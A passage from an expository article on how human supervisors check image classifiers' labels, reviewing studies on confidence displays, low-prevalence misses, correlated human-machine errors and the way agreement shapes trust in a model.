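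Nizri and colleagues did manage to bring people's decisions closer to the predictions, by adjusting the numbers for the way people read them. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

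where p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction runs the formula backwards. If people treat 90% as though it were roughly 80%, the system displays 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%.

In both experiments, people's decisions correlated more strongly with the corrected numbers than with the plain calibrated ones. The corrected numbers were more extreme, but that probably wasn't the only reason, because one group saw similar numbers paired with random outcomes, and their decisions followed the predictions significantly less closely.

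The correction, though, suits someone deciding whether to move a picnic indoors better than a supervisor looking for errors. Some of the predictions are wrong, so following them more closely would not always help the supervisor. The correction would also raise a calibrated 75% to well over 80%, so a label that should have a yellow border would get a green one.

### Looking at a wrong label and accepting it

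A supervisor who does look at a confident error may still accept it if the item is difficult. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). Each of the 184 participants answered 20 puzzles, choosing from five options. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system and were told that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer.

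The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right. They call confidence calibrated when it is high for a right suggestion and low for a wrong one. This is closer to a perfect ranking than to calibration in the usual sense, which describes an average over many items. Confidence was calibrated in the researchers' sense on eight puzzles, reversed on seven, and moderate on the other five.

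Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the system showed high confidence in right suggestions and low confidence in wrong ones. When this pattern was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, partly because participants accepted wrong suggestions more readily when they came with high confidence, and partly because they kept their own wrong answers when a right suggestion came with low confidence.

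Fregosi and colleagues measured each fault with a ratio of odds, in which a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. For people who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, the ratio was 0.14 when confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high. People gave up right answers more often when confidence was high, but they still kept them more often than not. The other fault was much bigger. For people who began with a wrong answer and then saw a right suggestion, the ratio was about 0.5 when confidence was high and about 6 when it was low. So most people who could have benefited from a low-confidence suggestion did not take it.

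The comparison is imperfect because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. The puzzles with misleading confidence may have been harder, or people may have learned something along the way, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities. The puzzles were also so hard that people in a pilot study got only about 26% of them right without help, when guessing would get 20%. Participants therefore knew little that could help them judge a confident suggestion, whereas nearly anyone can see that a picture labelled "dog" shows a cat. In the fifteen-picture task, misleading confidence probably has much less effect on someone who does look at the picture, but it could have a large effect on a supervisor checking rare bird species or faint shadows on a scan.

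This weakens the case for the yellow-first rule when the items are difficult. Reaching a wrong label with a green border in time doesn't help if the supervisor believes the label because its border is green. Yellow borders on right labels also do more harm. In the fifteen-picture task, each one took a glance to check, but a supervisor who is unsure of the answer may override a right label because its border is yellow.

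Stated confidence may also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves aligned with the confidence of the AI system they worked with. A supervisor who feels certain after checking a green label may feel that way partly because of the border.

People are also not good at telling when the signal is misleading them. Participants in a study by Fregosi and colleagues rated the usefulness of each suggestion from 1 to 4. Suggestions with high confidence averaged 2.48 and those with low confidence 1.87. Whether the confidence was appropriate made a much smaller difference, 2.21 compared with 2.09. Supervisors' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the borders mark the right labels.

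Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that exaggerating an AI system's confidence could improve its users' final accuracy. This result and that of the puzzle experiment can both be right. If people ignore too much good advice, raising the stated confidence of all the advice will make them accept more of it, which will improve their accuracy overall as long as most of the advice is good. In the puzzle experiment, half of the suggestions were wrong, and the misleading confidence was attached to particular ones. A supervisor's job is to find the minority of labels that are wrong, and a display that makes every label more persuasive makes this harder.

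### What a confidence display is for

Displaying confidence does not always help. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) cites four studies as evidence that it does not guarantee better joint performance of people and AI, or appropriate reliance on AI. According to Nizri and colleagues, one of the four, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to a model's performance but were not enough to improve joint decisions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Ling, Zhang and Du, 2024) also describes earlier results on transparency as mixed. In a 2021 experiment by Ingram and colleagues, on which Warmsley and colleagues modelled their task, an image classifier's confidence did not raise people's trust in it. Nizri and colleagues also report that Barbosa and colleagues (2022) added probabilities to a classifier's labels for ambiguous pictures of animals and found no significant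 improvement in how appropriately people trusted the labels.

Part of the explanation may be how each experiment displayed confidence. When people see one item at a time, a number beside the label can help only by changing their judgment of that item. The number adds little if they can already judge the item well, and if they can't, they have no easy way to tell whether to believe the number. On a page of 15 pictures, the border also directs people to some pictures before others. That can help even someone who judges every picture perfectly, because they may not have time to judge them all.

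The form of the signal also varies. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues displayed all of a classifier's candidate labels in shades of colour, with darker shades for higher confidence. The shades show which other answers are plausible. A yellow border doesn't show this, but it lets a supervisor take in 15 pictures at a glance. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of display directly, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

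The strongest argument for the yellow-only rule comes from a setting where attention is scarce. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In their analysis, this was close to efficient. The best policy they found leaves the confident cases to the AI and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added almost nothing.

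In the picture task, the yellow-only rule cannot earn a competent supervisor extra money, because each page lasts its full time whatever the supervisor does. Stopping early only gives the supervisor a rest. Outside the laboratory, the supervisor can use the saved time for other things. Leaving a confident label unchecked makes sense when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, is less than the cost of checking it. Suppose a company has 10,000 confident labels, each check costs 5 cents and each missed error costs $2. Checking them all costs $500. If 1% are wrong, the missed errors would cost $200, so the company should leave the labels unchecked. If 10% are wrong, they would cost $2,000, so it should check every label. The company can't find out the error rate among confident labels by looking only at the labels marked as unsure.

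## Checking every item

Complete checking means looking at every item, whatever the classifier signals about it. Ana did this when she looked at all 15 pictures on the page before accepting any label. A supervisor can glance at each picture just to see whether the label fits, such as whether a picture labelled "dog" shows a dog.Aclassifying the picture afresh takes longer, because the supervisor works out what it shows before considering the label. The two methods barely differ for a clear photograph of a cat, but if the photograph is blurred, someone who glances at it with the word "dog" in mind may well see a dog.

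The fifteen-picture task allows 18 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per picture, which is enough for little more than a glance. At the made-up speeds used earlier (0.8 seconds to look, 2 more to correct), looking at every picture takes 12 seconds and leaves time for three corrections. A page with five wrong labels would take 22 seconds. A supervisor who works through it in order gets to about 12 pictures and leaves about one error. The yellow-first supervisor in the earlier example had time to correct all five because the borders marked the mislabeled pictures.

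Supervisors who check every item don't need to know how good the classifier's confidence signal is, because they look at confident errors along with every other label. But the case for complete checking assumes that people notice a wrong label when they look at it, that they have no better use for the time, and that their changes improve the labels overall.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

The rarer a target is, the more often people searching for it miss it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in displays made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

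How often people miss rare targets varies a lot between tasks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear on a tenth of trials or fewer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that, for much rarer targets, detection fell roughly with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. In that study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a screening game searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

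Experts miss things too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

A supervisor is searching for wrong labels, so the prevalence of targets is the classifier's error rate. As the classifier improves, each remaining error therefore becomes harder to catch. Suppose the miss rates from the tool search applied to a batch of 1,000 labels, all of which the supervisor checked. If 500 were wrong, the supervisor would find 465, or about one for every two labels checked. If ten were wrong, the supervisor would find seven, or one for every 143 checked. The second batch would still end up with far fewer errors, mostly because the classifier made fewer to begin with.

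Two explanations of the low-prevalence effect are common. People may want more evidence before they report a target, and they may give up sooner when they haven't found one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence usually reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that people do both. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* disputes the second explanation, at least for dynamic search.

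Making people slow down did not help when Wolfe and others tried it, which suggests that people don't miss rare targets simply because they give up too soon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forced slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms, which for a supervisor would mean changing more correct labels.

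The effect is probably weaker in the fifteen-picture task. In the experiments described earlier, one to five labels per page (7% to 33%) were wrong, so only the most accurate classifiers made errors as rare as the targets in these studies. A cat that fills its picture is also much easier to see than a tool in a heap of translucent objects. Easier material seems to weaken the effect. In *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, people looked for a rotated scene in a rapid stream of upright ones. They missed more of the rotated scenes when these were rare, but the increase was smaller for nature scenes than for urban scenes, which take more attention to process.

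Even in simple displays, though, people miss some targets. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people searching for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5% to 10% of the Ts. They cite evidence that these misses are largely random, so missing a T once hardly changes the chance of missing it again in the same display. A second look would therefore catch most of the missed Ts, but a supervisor with 1.2 seconds per picture has no time for one.

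### Looking for faults in chocolate

Most of the search experiments above did not involve a machine, but *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tracked people's eyes while they worked with one. Participants inspected photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had up to five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a fault. The faults were only about 20 pixels across. Before each photograph, participants read whether an AI system had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the place where the system had supposedly found the fault. The researchers scripted the verdicts and the boxes, and 70% of them were correct.

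They ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. The second version used only fractures, the hardest fault to see, and gave clearer results:

| What the AI system did | Wrong decisions, verdict only | Wrong decisions, verdict and box | Decision time, verdict only | Decision time, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a faulty mould faulty, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
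| Called a faulty mould faulty, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Called a faulty mould okay, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Called an intact mould okay, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Called an intact mould faulty, box on intact chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

In the verdict-only half, the first two rows looked the same to participants, because there were no boxes to be right or wrong.

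Over all trials, the boxes cut wrong decisions from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But boxes in the wrong place did harm. With these, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 and looked at the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Müller and colleagues think that participants looked in the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the verdict "faulty" was a mistake.

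The faulty moulds that the system called okay are the closest match to a wrong label with a green border. In the verdict-only half, participants looked at or near the fault in 69% of these trials. In the other 31%, they ran out of time or stopped before reaching it. They reported a fault in only 57%, so in at least 12% of trials they looked at or near the fault and still passed the mould. Two-thirds of all the moulds were faulty, so rarity can't explain these misses.

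The verdict also affected people who searched for themselves. Without boxes, they missed 43% of faults after the message "okay" and about 32% after "faulty", although the faults were of the same kind. As with the logic puzzles, a misleading signal can affect even someone who checks every item.

Müller and colleagues also found that when the box was in the wrong place, most people spent a medium amount of time searching the mould, while a few searched at length and a few hardly searched at all. "I checked every picture" could likewise mean anything from a glance at each one to a careful inspection.

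### What the time could have bought

Müller and colleagues point out that extensive cross-checking is not always beneficial. They doubt that it makes sense to spend a lot of effort finding the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI system might have missed. One study they cite, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), measured the drawbacks of that effort.

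Participants running a simulated chemical plant did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system judged the quality of passing containers. In the second of four experiments, 80 students could check any of the system's verdicts against data that were always correct. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not place orders. For some groups nearly all the alarms were true, and for others nearly all were false.

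People whose alarms were 90% true mostly acted on them without checking, but people whose alarms were 90% false checked almost every one. The researchers had expected people to check least when they could already be fairly sure of the answer, as both groups could. Ignoring an alarm in the second group carried the same 10% risk of a mistake, and the same penalty, as acting on one in the first. People apparently found it worse to overlook a real problem than to act on a false alarm.

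All this checking made their decisions very accurate. The group with 90% false alarms made the right decision on 98% of alarms, and would have got 90% right by ignoring them all. But their other work suffered. Participants in the three groups where at least half the alarms were false placed an average of 60.5 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with 74.7 in the corresponding groups of the first experiment, where checking was impossible.

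Checking almost everything seems to have lost points overall for the group with 90% false alarms and gained points for the group with 70%. A right decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and an order earned 1.5. Checking led to 14 fewer orders, or about 21 fewer points. With 90% false alarms, there were about 42 alarms in a block, so raising accuracy from 90% to 98% gained about 13 points. With 70% false alarms, there were about 47 alarms, and raising accuracy from 70% to 95% gained about 47 points. This calculation is rough because the order counts are averages over three groups and the comparison is between separate experiments.

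The habit was also hard to change. When Manzey and colleagues made a check take 14 seconds instead of 8, people checked only slightly less. People whose alarms were 90% false began to ignore most of them only after the researchers added a third task.

Supervisors in the fifteen-picture task have no other work to neglect, but an employee who checks labels between other duties is in much the same position as the people running the simulated plant.

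### Changes that make the labels worse

Manzey's participants wasted effort, but their checks could not mislead them. A supervisor's own judgment can. Suppose a classifier gets a share a of labels right, and a supervisor who looks at all of them corrects a share h of the wrong labels and spoils a share f of the right ones. Accuracy goes up only if

(1 − a) × h > a × f.

If the classifier is right on two-thirds of items and the supervisor corrects 80% of its errors, the supervisor can wrongly change up to 40% of the right labels before lowering overall accuracy. At the same correction rate, the limit is 6% for a classifier that is right on 93% of items and 0.8% for one that is right on 99%.

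In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had people look for a knife in X-ray pictures of bags, with and without an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with the predictions of several statistical models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgments. The closest match was the least efficient model, in which the person goes along with the aid at random half of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would score 86.5% this way, which is better than working without the aid but worse than the 93% they would get by leaving every decision to it. Varying the frequency of knives and the timing of the aid's verdict made little difference to performance.

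The model fits people's scores, but that does not show that they behaved at random. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found a similar shortfall when people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Advice from an algorithm made the average participant more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Participants fell short partly because they overturned its correct decisions and partly because they failed to correct its errors. Those who trusted it more gained more from its advice but also accepted more of its mistakes. Results varied a lot between participants, and nearly half did at least as well as the algorithm.

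Both tasks are hard for people, and in both, people had to give an answer for every item. In batch review, a correct label stays unless the supervisor changes it, and few people will change "cat" to "dog" under a clear picture of a cat. The risk that supervisors will replace correct labels with wrong ones is more serious when the classifier is better at the task than they are, as it might be with rare birds or faint shadows on a scan.

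### When it pays to check everything

The company in the earlier example paid 5 cents per check and lost $2 for each wrong label it missed. If its supervisor caught every error, checking would pay once more than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. If the supervisor instead catches 70% of the errors and changes 0.5% of the right labels to wrong ones, which also cost $2 each, the break-even point rises to about 4.3%. With the same error rates, it falls to 1.4% if a check takes only a glance and costs 1 cent.

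Checking every item makes most sense when the classifier makes many errors and each one is quick to spot. A tight time limit complicates this, because each correction leaves less time to check the remaining items.

The confidence signal matters because the break-even point applies to each group of labels separately. A supervisor who has reason to check the yellow labels has just as much reason to check the green ones if both are wrong equally often. But if nearly all the wrong labels are yellow, the error rate among green labels may be well below the break-even point, so checking them is not worthwhile. Some participants in the experiment by Harris and colleagues checked every label, although all the wrong ones had yellow borders.

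High stakes also favour complete checking, but less strongly if the supervisor makes mistakes. If the cost of a wrong final label rises from $2 to $200, the break-even point for the same supervisor, at 5 cents a check, drops only from 4.3% to about 0.7%, because each right label that the supervisor makes wrong now costs $200 as well. The break-even point would drop to about 0.04% if those mistakes still cost only $2 each, for example because someone would look at the item again before acting on the change. A scan for bleeding in the head may be closer to this second case if a second doctor reviews every scan that the first marks as abnormal.

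## Comparing the classifier's answer with one's own

In own-answer comparison, the supervisor decides on a label for an item and compares it with the classifier's. The supervisor has reason to accept the classifier's label if the two match, and to look again or override it if they don't. A supervisor can do this for every item on a page or only for a few.

Supervisors who read the classifier's label before forming their own answer are judging a suggestion rather than working from the item alone. The label can then influence their answer, much as the message "okay" led the chocolate inspectors to miss more faults. Some interfaces hide the machine's answer until the person has given one. The fifteen-picture task does not, so its supervisors can only try to look at the picture first.

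### What a match is worth

Take a supervisor who is right on 80% of items when working alone, and a classifier that is right on 90%. There are two categories, and the errors are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on the items the supervisor gets wrong. Out of 1,000 items:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 720 | 80 |
| Supervisor wrong | 180 | 20 |

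With only two categories, two wrong answers are always the same answer. The supervisor and the classifier therefore agree on 740 items, and 720 of those labels are right, or 97%. In general, if the supervisor is right with probability s and the classifier with probability c,

P(label is right | they agree) = sc / (sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)).

The supervisor and the classifier disagree on the other 260 items, and the classifier is right on 180 of them, or 69%. A supervisor who overrides the classifier at every disagreement corrects 80 errors but replaces 180 correct labels with wrong ones. The final accuracy is 80%, ten points lower than if the supervisor had left the classifier's labels alone. Whatever the classifier's accuracy, this strategy gives the same accuracy as the supervisor working alone, because every item ends up with the supervisor's own answer.

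The comparison is still useful because the 260 disagreements contain 80 of the classifier's 100 errors. Those cases are good candidates for a longer look or a second opinion.

With clear photographs of cats and dogs, however, the supervisor is usually right when the two disagree. If the supervisor is right 99% of the time and the classifier 80% (about its accuracy in Meyers and colleagues' version of the task), the supervisor is right in 96% of disagreements, so overriding the classifier every time they disagree is a good rule.

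This all assumes the supervisor answered independently. Suppose that reading the label first makes the 80%-accurate supervisor go along with the classifier in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They now agree on 870 items instead of 740, but only 93% of those labels are right, so agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. The supervisor also notices only 40 of the classifier's 100 errors instead of 80.

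More categories make a match more informative, because two wrong answers can differ. With ten categories and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the supervisor and the classifier would choose the same wrong label on only about two of the 20 items they both get wrong. A label they agree on would then be right 99.7% of the time. But real mistakes are not spread evenly. For example, people and classifiers both confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships.

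### When both make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the person and the classifier make errors independently. A dark or blurred picture is hard for both, and a classifier trained on human labels may have learned some of the labelers' mistakes. The next table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 90%, with two categories and 1,000 items, and changes only the number of items that both get wrong.

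| Items both get wrong | Items they agree on | Agreed labels that are right | Classifier's errors that the supervisor disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 100% | 100 of 100 |
| 20 (independent errors) | 740 | 97% | 80 of 100 |
| 50 | 800 | 94% | 50 of 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 89% | 0 of 100 |

When the supervisor and the classifier make more of the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. In the bottom row, a label that the supervisor agrees with is slightly less likely to be right than one the supervisor has not looked at, and whenever the two disagree, the supervisor is wrong.

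To measure how much human and machine errors overlap, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared three sets of human labels with 13 classifiers on 10,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". Each set of human labels was about 82% accurate, and the classifiers ranged from 84.5% to 90%. For one pair, a human set at 81.9% and a classifier at 85.0%, at least one was right on 95.8% of the pictures, so both were wrong on 4.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 2.7%.

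The errors overlapped, but not by much. Even if the person and the classifier always chose the same wrong label when both were wrong, about 94% of the labels they agreed on would be right, compared with 96% if their errors were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues found that people and classifiers tended to choose different wrong labels. However, careless slips by the people who supplied the labels would look like independent errors, so a more careful supervisor might make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the classifier.

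A second classifier is a poor substitute for a person's own answer, because the errors of two classifiers overlapped far more than those of a person and a classifier. The same classifier and the most accurate of the 13 were both wrong on 7.7% of the pictures, about five times the 1.5% expected if their errors were independent. Classifiers resembled one another more than they resembled people even when the researchers trained them on different sets of human labels or used different network designs.

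*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, by Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, reports a less reassuring result for faces. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, without being told what two face recognition models had concluded. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. People had more trouble with pairs that a model got wrong, and even more with pairs that both models got wrong.

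However, the overlap depended on the kind of mistake, a difference that an average figure would hide. When the models wrongly declared two different people to be the same, the human answer repeated the mistake on only 4.8% of 126 pairs, but when the models failed to recognise one person in two photographs, people often failed too. A supervisor of such a system could rely on their own answer to expose false matches, but it would help much less in finding missed ones.

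### Judging the classifier by how often it agrees

As well as checking individual labels, people can use agreement to judge the classifier as a whole, especially when nobody tells them how accurate it is. If the classifier keeps giving the answers they would have given, it is presumably good.

There is some sense in this. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the expected rate of agreement for independent errors, which in the notation used here is

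agreement rate = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c).

The supervisor who is right 80% of the time and the classifier that is right 90% of the time agree on 74% of cases. A supervisor who treated that agreement rate as the classifier's accuracy would underestimate it by 16 points, but would still rank a better classifier above a worse one. A supervisor who is right only half the time would learn nothing from the agreement rate, because they would agree with every classifier half the time.

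Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement on the questions they feel sure about. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. They tested it with a task in which participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the box with more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants answered, said how sure they were, heard advice from one of several virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. About half of them also heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the others had no feedback on individual answers.

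In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers influenced participants' answers more, even among participants without feedback. Participants also tended to rate these advisers as more competent, but in the group without feedback the difference was not statistically reliable.

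The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. The table shows two of the four advisers over 20 questions. The participant answers 14 of these correctly and six incorrectly.

| | Agrees with the participant's right answers | Agrees with the participant's wrong answers | Total agreement | Adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's mistakes | 11 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
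| Corrects the participant's mistakes | 11 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

People without feedback rated advisers as more competent the more the advisers agreed with them, and their ratings did not reliably reflect accuracy. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far the advice changed their answers, so they had picked up something about it that did not appear in their ratings. People with feedback judged advisers mostly by accuracy, although they still gave some extra credit for agreement.

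A third experiment tested the role of confidence. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but one agreed more when the participant was right and sure, and another when the participant was right and unsure. People rated the first of these highest when they got no feedback, but preferred the second when they did. The second was more useful because a person who is already sure gains little from hearing the same answer. Some comparisons between advisers were not statistically significant, including the one between these two without feedback, so this experiment is weaker support than the second experiment.

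People may judge a classifier differently from these advisers, who had faces and voices. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested the idea with machine learning models. Participants from Mechanical Turk read 22 facts about a speed date, such as how attractive one person found the other, and predicted whether that person wanted to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

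In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 dates on which a pilot study had shown that people felt sure of themselves. At least 80% of the pilot participants had given the same answer on each of these, and on six of the 20 that confident majority was wrong. Everyone saw the same dates, but with one of three scripted models. All three were right on 14 of the 20:

- One gave the majority's answer every time, so it repeated all six of the majority's mistakes.
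- One gave the majority's answer on 14 dates and corrected three of the six mistakes.
- One gave it on only eight. It corrected all six mistakes, but was wrong on six dates that the majority got right.

Participants then predicted the outcomes of ten harder dates without feedback. The three models made identical predictions on these dates. When participants disagreed with their model, those whose model had agreed with them most often before switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least often. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and they switched more often whether the model was right or wrong. They also considered their model more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models were equally accurate.

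A classifier that shares its supervisor's mistakes looks reliable to the supervisor, who then checks it less carefully even though its errors are the hardest for them to catch. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the classifier agrees with the supervisor 90% of the time, and the supervisor can't catch any of its errors. An equally accurate classifier with independent errors agrees only 74% of the time, so it looks worse.

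Telling people how accurate a model has been seems to be enough to stop them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. They then relied on the model more if its stated accuracy was higher, and earlier agreement no longer had a reliable effect of its own. People who learned that their model was 80% accurate relied on it slightly less when it had often agreed with them, though chance could explain the difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people whose accurate model had often disagreed with them began to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been reasonable, because by the agreement formula, a person who agrees only half the time with a model that is right 80% of the time is right about half the time.

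Participants in the study by Meyers and colleagues learned after every page how they had done, so they probably relied less on whether the classifier agreed with them to judge its quality. Supervisors in the 2025 study by Harris and colleagues got no such feedback until the end, so they had more reason to rely on agreement. Neither experiment measured how much people relied on it.

There has not been much follow-up on classifiers. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) still said that only a few works had studied reliance without performance feedback, and cited Lu and Yin as its example. *Psychology of advisor choice* builds on Pescetelli and Yeung's model of how people evaluate advisers. For machine learning models, the evidence comes largely from one task with paid online workers. Participants also had to make a decision about every date, so the experiments show whether people accepted a prediction they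 had seen. They don't show whether agreement makes a supervisor in batch review stop looking, though that is plausible.

### How sure the supervisor is

Overriding the classifier at every disagreement lowers accuracy when the classifier is better than the supervisor on average. But the supervisor's accuracy varies from item to item, and they usually have some sense of which of their answers are likely to be right. Suppose the supervisor, who is right on 80% of items overall, is right on 95% of the half they feel sure about and 65% of the other half. The classifier is right on 90% of each half, with independent errors and two categories as before.

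| Supervisor's rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never override | 90% |
| Override at every disagreement | 80% |
| Override only when sure | 92.5% |

When the supervisor and the classifier disagree, the supervisor is right about two times in three if they feel sure and about one time in six if they are unsure. The third rule uses the supervisor's label when they feel sure and keeps the classifier's when they are unsure.

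When there are two categories and the supervisor's errors are independent of the classifier's, an override is more likely to help than harm if the supervisor is more likely than the classifier to be right about that item. A supervisor who is 85% sure should therefore keep a label with a calibrated confidence of 95% and override one at 60%. More refined ways to combine two judgments exist, but this rule works better than both of the simpler ones.

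The rule depends on the supervisor's confidence being calibrated too. Lu and Yin built their first experiment from speed dates that most people got wrong with high confidence, and they had no trouble finding them. On those six dates, a person following the rule would have overridden a correct model every time. Speed dating may be an unusually bad case, because other people's attractions are hard to predict and everyone has theories about them. People probably have a better idea of whether they can tell a cat from a dog. In the dot task, accuracy had a small effect without feedback, which Pescetelli and Yeung would expect if people's confidence carried information about whether they were right.

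Confidence also doesn't help with shared mistakes. If the supervisor and the classifier both mistake a fox for a dog, there is no disagreement to feel sure or unsure about, and agreeing may even make the supervisor more confident. Seeing the classifier's confidence first could distort the supervisor's own. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved towards the machine's. The rule therefore works as intended only if the supervisor decides on both an answer and a degree of confidence before looking at the classifier's.

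Even well-founded confidence does not always change what people do. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, the models were equally accurate, but the groups differed in how sure people felt about the dates on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on dates they felt sure about made people rely less on the model later if their agreements had also come on dates they felt sure about, but made no significant difference if the agreements had come on dates they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on something they do know. The result needs repeating, because the rate of agreement differed between groups and the researchers had to restrict the analysis to 308 participants.

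Confidence can also lead a supervisor to spend less time on the comparison. Pescetelli and Yeung describe earlier findings that confident people ask for advice less often and change their answers less when they get it. Some of this work was later published by Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*. A confident supervisor may therefore override the classifier quickly without reconsidering their own answer much. This does little damage when the task is easy, such as telling cats from dogs, but much more when it is hard, such as identifying rare birds.

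### Keeping it for selected items

One objection is that a supervisor who works out their own answer to every item doesn't need a classifier. The organisation pays for a full set of human labels, and if the supervisor overrides the classifier at every disagreement, those are the only labels it gets. Even the better rule in the last table gains only 2.5 points over leaving the classifier alone, and it requires the supervisor to answer all 1,000 items. Working out answers can also be slow. Participants in the face study averaged about half a minute per pair, while supervisors have 1.2 seconds per picture in the slower version of the fifteen-picture task.

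The objection is a good one against supervisors comparing their own answer with the classifier's on every item. It is much weaker if they do so only where a second answer is likely to change something. Items that the classifier labels with low stated confidence are natural candidates. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as their confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell only slightly, and that people were more accurate than the classifiers where the classifiers were least confident.

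In the simplest version of this, Liu and colleagues kept the classifier's label when its confidence was above a cut-off of 60% and used the human label otherwise. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1% for one classifier and from 90.0% to 92.7% for the best one, although the human labels were only 82% accurate. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off after comparing the results at several.

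Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues made a similar calculation for faces. The two models together were right on 93.5% of pairs. If people reviewed the pairs starting with those the models were least certain about, a tenth of the full reviewing work would correct 148 of the models' 363 errors and raise accuracy by about three percentage points. A random tenth of the pairs would have contained only about 36 errors. The calculation used answers that people had already given, and counted each of the 180 correctly matched pairs in the sample 28 times to stand in for the rest. No one has shown that supervisors who see the models' verdicts would do as well.

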